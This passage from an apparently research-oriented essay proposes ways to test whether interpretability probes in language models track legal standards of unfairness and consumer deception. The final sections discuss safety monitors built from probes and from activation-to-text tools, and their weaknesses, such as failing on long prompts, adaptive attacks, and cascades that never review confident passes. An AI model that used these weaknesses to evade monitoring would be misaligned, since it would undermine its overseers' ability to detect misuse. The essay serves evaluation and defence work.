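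However, the prompts named all five principles, and many of the cases are famous enough that a model may have memorized them. Free speech cases also tend to concern different subjects from privacy cases. At most, the result shows that the models represent which principle is at stake, not whether someone violated it. Steering was also unreliable. In 25 trials, steering away from a principle removed it from five answers but made it more prominent in seven.

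### Unfair terms and unequal shares

Research on unfair contract terms is closer to the legal standard, but it mostly concerns how well models classify clauses, not what happens inside the models. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training and prompting models to find potentially unfair clauses in terms of service. Its data came from CLAUDETTE, a project that uses machine learning to compare such clauses with a legal taxonomy. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes this comparison as aligning varied contractual language with a fixed set of legal categories.

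Such a list can help a great deal. In *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025), GPT-4o's AUROC for detecting unfavourable financial terms rose from 0.56 to 0.80 when the prompt included a taxonomy of them. But the taxonomy turns a standard into rules, and good results on the listed kinds of terms don't show how a model would judge an unlisted kind. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) analyses the terms of generative AI services for unfairness under EU consumer law, and researchers could use its codebook to label newer examples.

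In economic games, "unfairness" usually means an unequal split. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that language models punished unequal splits in an almost all-or-none way and were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) intervenes on a model's internals and measures the effect by whether the model accepts a share of 100 tokens. An unequal split may be unfair in the everyday sense, but these games don't test the legal elements separately.

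Even a model's direct judgment that something is unfair can depend on irrelevant cues. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that models' judgments of whether sentences described something fair shifted when only the gender or pronoun changed.

### Varying the three elements

None of these studies varies injury, avoidability and offsetting benefit independently. A researcher could start to do so with four invented cases about a company that sells internet-connected heaters.

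| What the company does | What changes | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off every heater for a freezing night, without notice, to save on server costs | Nothing | Yes |
| Does the same for one minute in July | Injury | No |
| Gives a week's notice and lets any customer keep the heater on by pressing a button | Avoidability | No |
| Switches the heaters off because of a newly discovered fault that could start fires that night | Offsetting benefit | No |

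A detector that leaves out one of the elements will give the wrong answer in at least one case. Without avoidability, for example, it has no basis for distinguishing the third case from the first. A detector of group disparity also fails, because the company treats all its customers alike in every case. A researcher could further separate disparity from unfairness by adding a version of the July case in which the company switches off the heaters in only one neighbourhood, which creates a disparity without a substantial injury.

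These cases also separate unfairness from lying, because nobody in them has to say anything false. But they are easy cases, and a model that gets them right might still misjudge cases where the injury and the benefit are nearly equal.

### The case for the simpler target

An engineer building a hiring tool may reasonably prefer the group criterion because it is easy to measure and an outsider can repeat the test without sharing the engineer's views about fairness. It also leaves a developer less room to explain away an awkward result. Karvonen and Marks had a clear target and came close to meeting it, which would have been much harder if they had first needed agreement on which rejections were unfair.

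The study supports the claim that editing race and gender directions reduces gaps in interview rates. Reducing these gaps may not require a general representation of unfairness, and it is valuable whether or not the model understands why they are wrong.

A model that reviews other people's decisions, however, has to detect race to recognise that a landlord rejects only Black applicants. An edit that moves every applicant to the midpoint might make this harder. Karvonen and Marks don't aim to erase all knowledge of race and gender, but they don't test whether an edited model can still recognise discrimination.

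## Designing a study that could support the claim

The hiring study could test its claim directly because anyone can count interviews, but a claim that a model tracks a standard needs several kinds of evidence, which Gupta and colleagues sort in a useful way. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, in a given setting and according to a given evaluator. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety in realistic use, and researchers generally have to study people to confirm effects on people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

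The levels of evidence don't have to be established in order, because a study can establish a narrow mechanism without first showing that the mechanism does any harm. Gupta and colleagues think behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating it further. Functional evidence makes a stronger case for restricting its deployment, and causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety arguments that have to hold in unfamiliar conditions.

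"The model tracks the standard" can mean that the model's verdicts follow the standard. This is a behavioural claim, and testing it doesn't require looking inside the model. It can also mean that an internal state follows the standard and helps produce the verdicts, which is a causal-mechanistic claim. A probe's accuracy fits neither claim well, because it describes the model's internals without intervening on them.

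### Stating the claim and its rivals

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks the standard "misleading to a reasonable consumer". The numbers in this design are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

Gupta and colleagues' checklist begins with a definition of one to three sentences in measurable terms. In this study, a seller's statement is misleading if a reasonable member of its audience would come away with a false belief about the product. Every case concerns a fact that buyers care about, so materiality doesn't vary. The definition leaves out the seller's intent, so it is closer to consumer law than to most AI research on deception.

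The claim is that a hidden state at a particular layer represents this property across different kinds of sales conduct, and that the model uses it to judge sellers. The checklist also calls for two to five rival explanations. The hidden state might instead track suspicious vocabulary, the presence of a false sentence, an inexperienced customer, the prompt writers' habits, or a few well-known sales tricks. Writing these explanations down before collecting data makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

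### Building the cases

Each prompt contains the facts about a product, a description of the customer and a quotation from the seller. The facts are easy to leave out by mistake. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, and found that 27 had at least one version that omitted the fact needed to recognise the deception. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation, but the prompt omits the fact that the donation never happened, so a model that complies may be treating the donation as real.

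The researcher then crosses the verdict with literal falsity. These statements are about a refurbished laptop whose battery lasts two hours.

| | Misleading | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a false sentence | "The battery is as good as new." | "Our old advert said, 'The battery is as good as new.' That's wrong. It lasts two hours." |
| Every sentence is true | "This model ran for ten hours in the manufacturer's tests." | "The battery lasts two hours." |

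The misleading truth and the quoted falsehood correspond to tests (a) and (b) from the legal cases. In each of the four groups, half of the prompts also contain a word that often appears in accounts of cheating, such as "hidden" or "scam", which gives eight cells of equal size. Such words can appear in honest prompts too, for example when a seller truthfully says that there are no hidden charges.

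Another set of prompts, separate from these cells, varies the audience, as in test (c). "It's only done 900 charge cycles" could reassure a first-time buyer, but a technician would know from it that the battery is probably worn out. The set also needs statements that mislead only experts. A technician might read the date code "2626" as the 26th week of 2026 and assume the battery is nearly new, when it has run day and night in a shop display. Most first-time buyers wouldn't understand the code. With both kinds of statement in the set, neither the seller's words alone nor the type of customer alone predicts the verdict.

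### Asking people

To judge whether a seller's statement about a battery is deceptive, the study should begin by showing readers from the intended audience only what the customer would see, then asking what they now believe about the battery. This counts a reader who falls for a half-truth as misled. Asking whether the statement sounds deceptive would measure only how it sounds, and the same reader's answer would count as evidence that the seller was honest.

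A separate panel of 20 people gets the facts and the readers' answers, and votes on whether a reasonable customer would be misled. The panel members don't know which rival explanation each case is meant to test. Their votes stay in the data even when they disagree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their votes is a far better estimate than any single vote. If 14 of the 20 call a statement misleading, the probe's training label is 0.7 rather than 1.

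Recording who cast each vote also helps. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks, predicting the spread of votes and predicting how each annotator voted. If the panel splits ten to ten, with all the technicians on one side and all the first-time buyers on the other, the members may have disagreed about who the customer was. Describing the customer more clearly might remove the disagreement.

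### Holding out cases and freezing the probe

The main set has 2,400 cases, 200 for each of 12 kinds of conduct. Eight kinds appear in training. The other four, which might be cherry-picked reviews, rigged comparisons, buried renewal terms and invented shortages, appear only in the final test. Of the 1,600 cases from the first eight kinds, researchers use 800 to fit the probe, 400 to choose its layer and threshold, and 400 to test it. Each of these three groups has its own sentence frames and writers.

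It may be better to choose the probe that does best where the target conflicts with a nuisance, meaning some other attribute a probe might pick up, than to choose the most accurate probe. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested this on probes whose training data correlated the two. Choosing this way made the scores less dependent on the nuisance wherever the most accurate probe had been sensitive to it, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average.

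The researcher fixes everything before the final test, including the exact threshold rule. In one evaluation that Gupta and colleagues re-scored, 27% or 42% of answers were classed as misaligned, depending only on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

| Step | Rival explanation | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Put suspicious words in every group | Vocabulary | "Hidden" raises the scores of honest statements |
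| Include misleading truths and quoted falsehoods | Presence of a false sentence | Quoted falsehoods outscore misleading truths |
| Vary the audience in both directions | An inexperienced customer | Scores rise for first-time buyers whatever the seller says |
| Use new frames and writers | Habits of the prompt writers | Performance falls sharply on new frames |
| Use new kinds of conduct | A few familiar tricks | Performance is near chance on new kinds |
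| Train a text-only classifier on the same cases | Simple word patterns that nobody listed | It does about as well as the probe on new kinds |
| Freeze the probe | A different property fitted to each test | Only refitted probes succeed |

The text-only classifier should use short sequences of words or characters. A more capable classifier, such as another language model, might succeed by understanding the sales pitch, so its success wouldn't show that the data contained a shortcut.

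If a frozen probe fails on buried renewal terms but the model judges them correctly when asked, the failure is stronger evidence against the probe than against the model. The researcher would still have no support for the claim about this particular hidden state.

### How a good average hides a bad cell

Suppose the researcher also tests the probe on 1,000 ordinary sales messages, made up of 450 lies, 450 plain truths, 50 misleading truths and 50 quoted falsehoods. The table shows how often the probe ranks a misleading message above one that isn't misleading.

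| | Above plain truths | Above quoted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Misleading truths | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The pooled AUROC is an average of these four figures, weighted by the share of pairs in each cell:

AUROC = Σ (*n*ₐ/*n*₊)(*n*ᵦ/*n*₋) AUROCₐᵦ

Here *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of messages of each kind being compared, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of misleading and non-misleading messages. The result is about 0.92, even though the probe ranks misleading truths below quoted falsehoods 90% of the time, because that comparison makes up only 1% of the pairs. If the four kinds of message were equally common, the same probe would score 0.61. As with the 420 seller prompts, the researcher has to report the cells separately.

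Separate cells still don't reveal every dependence on a cue. Klein gives a simple proof. Let *T* be 1 if a statement is misleading and 0 if it isn't, let *N* be 1 if it contains a false sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe's score be

*s* = *T* + *αN*, with 0 < *α* < 1

If *α* is 0.8, lies score 1.8, misleading truths 1, quoted falsehoods 0.8 and plain truths 0. Every misleading statement scores above every non-misleading one, so all four cells have an AUROC of 1. But the score still depends heavily on literal falsity. If the effect of falsity adds up across claims, a seller who quotes and corrects two false claims could score 1.6, well above the 1 that an ordinary misleading truth scores.

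Klein detects this dependence by changing only the nuisance in a text, then comparing the shift in the probe's score with the shift from placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. In restaurant reviews, some probes for service quality had an AUROC statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. But rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in another. The placebo edits had little effect. When the training data broke the correlation between food and service, the shift in the first model fell to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate probes.

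In the sales study, the matching edit replaces a lie with a true statement that leaves readers with the same false belief. If the probe tracks whether customers are misled, its score should barely change. The readers' answers can confirm that the edit worked, which matters because Klein's two AI judges accepted only 41% of the edits to restaurant reviews. Klein treats passing such a test as necessary evidence that a probe measures a concept. Passing isn't sufficient, because the test covers only the nuisances that somebody has named.

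### Scoring contested cases

When the panel is divided, the researcher can compare the probe's output with the share of members who voted "misleading". The probe's raw score isn't a probability, so the researcher first uses the 400 development cases to convert scores into predicted shares. Three hypothetical detectors show why the scoring method matters.

| Panel's vote for "misleading" | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
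|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average gap from the vote | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

If only the majority verdict counted, A and C would tie, because both match the majority in the two cases that have one. The average gap favours A because A reflects how divided the panel was. Leonardelli and colleagues use Manhattan distance, which for yes-or-no labels is twice this gap. Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, where lower is meant to be better, but a perfect prediction can score worse than an imperfect one. A perfect prediction of a ten-to-ten split scores 0.69, while a prediction of 90% for a unanimous vote scores 0.11.

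Detector B gives the same answer every time and still beats C. A probe therefore has to beat a constant guess on the contested cases and be confident and correct on the clear ones. If it can't beat the constant, it may still track clear cases, but the researcher has no evidence that it tracks how contested a case is. A panel this small also limits how well any detector can do. If the wider population is evenly divided, a random panel of 20 will differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points on average.

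*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that measuring how well a model's outputs match the spread of human judgments doesn't test whether its decisions are good. In consumer law, a statement may be deceptive if 25% of readers come away with a false belief. A 25% panel vote for "misleading" instead measures disagreement about the verdict, and someone who confuses the two percentages could let a misleading advertisement through.

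### Intervening on new cases

The researcher uses cases from the familiar kinds of conduct to choose which direction or attention heads to change, then tests that change on cases from the four new kinds. Suppose removing the chosen direction narrows the gap between the model's "misleading" and "not misleading" scores by 40%, while removing random directions narrows it by 3%. This would show that the model's answers depend on something along that direction in cases not used to choose it.

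To test whether the effect is specific, the researcher asks the model other questions about the same prompts, such as whether each sentence is literally true and how much the customer knows. If those answers get worse by as much, the direction probably represents something broader than misleadingness. Gupta and colleagues cite work on refusal as a good precedent, in which removing one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests but left their scores on general benchmarks close to normal.

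The model should also do a second task, such as deciding whether the shop needs to add anything to its reply. If the intervention changes how often the model answers "misleading" but never changes that decision, it may have affected only the model's choice of word.

Patching can distinguish a record of the verdict from a record of the customer's inexperience. The researcher takes a hidden state from a case in which renewal terms mislead an inexperienced customer and copies it into two prompts addressed to a technician, one with the remark about 900 cycles and one with the date code. Either record would make the model more likely to call the remark misleading. But only a record of inexperience would make it less likely to call the date code misleading, because the code misleads only experts. A shift towards "not misleading" on the date code would therefore count against the claim.

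If all these tests succeeded, the researcher could say that, in this model and for these kinds of sales conduct, a particular internal state corresponds more closely to whether the conduct misleads customers than to any of the five rivals, and that the model uses that state.

### When a proxy is good enough

Twenty votes on each of 2,400 cases makes 48,000 votes, and a developer who only wants a useful monitor may reasonably ask whether they are worth the cost. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similarly practical view of its own work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving problems directly, measuring progress by empirical feedback.

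Law relies on proxies too. A safe harbour treats conduct as lawful if it meets stated conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission presumes that some kinds of claims are material. If a regulator doesn't have to work everything out from scratch in each case, it seems unfair to expect a monitor to do so.

This objection is strongest when the monitor is used for screening, where a detector decides which cases deserve a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes can be useful even if nobody has shown that they represent "misuse". A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states, and a language model can examine the requests on which the probe is uncertain. Consulting the language model about 8% of the time gave a lower error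 rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. The work has informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

Screening still needs tests on realistic cases. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, and their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapted to the defences. They also chose thresholds using different kinds of data from those in the test sets, which is good practice for any monitor that will receive unfamiliar inputs.

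The comparison with law also shows a weakness in this arrangement. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* notes that a company can rebut the Commission's presumptions, but in a cascade like the one for Gemini, only the uncertain cases get a second look. If the probe confidently passed every statement that is true but misleading, the language model would never review any of them. Developers could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of the confident verdicts.

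The objection is much weaker when someone attributes a concept to the model, for example by saying that it knew its answer would mislead the customer. If the probe was only detecting false sentences, that claim is unsupported, even if the alarm was justified. Gupta and colleagues accept that it can be right to act on uncertain evidence, especially when the potential harm is great, but they object to describing such evidence as settled. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Getting this wrong could lead a developer to fix the wrong problem.

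The objection is weakest when a developer wants assurance that a model will behave well in new situations, because that is where a proxy might stop matching the standard. Developers increasingly want interpretability to help provide this assurance. Lindsey expects that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as more of their reasoning happens internally, which makes monitoring hidden states more urgent.

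Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One network turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

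A description such as "the seller is misleading the customer" is easier to read than a probe's score, but the tool that produces it could rely on the same cues. Researchers could check this by running the tool on the misleading truths and quoted falsehoods. Meanwhile, it seems reasonable to use such a monitor alongside other checks, which may catch what it misses. Removing those checks would require evidence from many more than four new kinds of conduct, preferably including some devised by people trying to evade the monitor.
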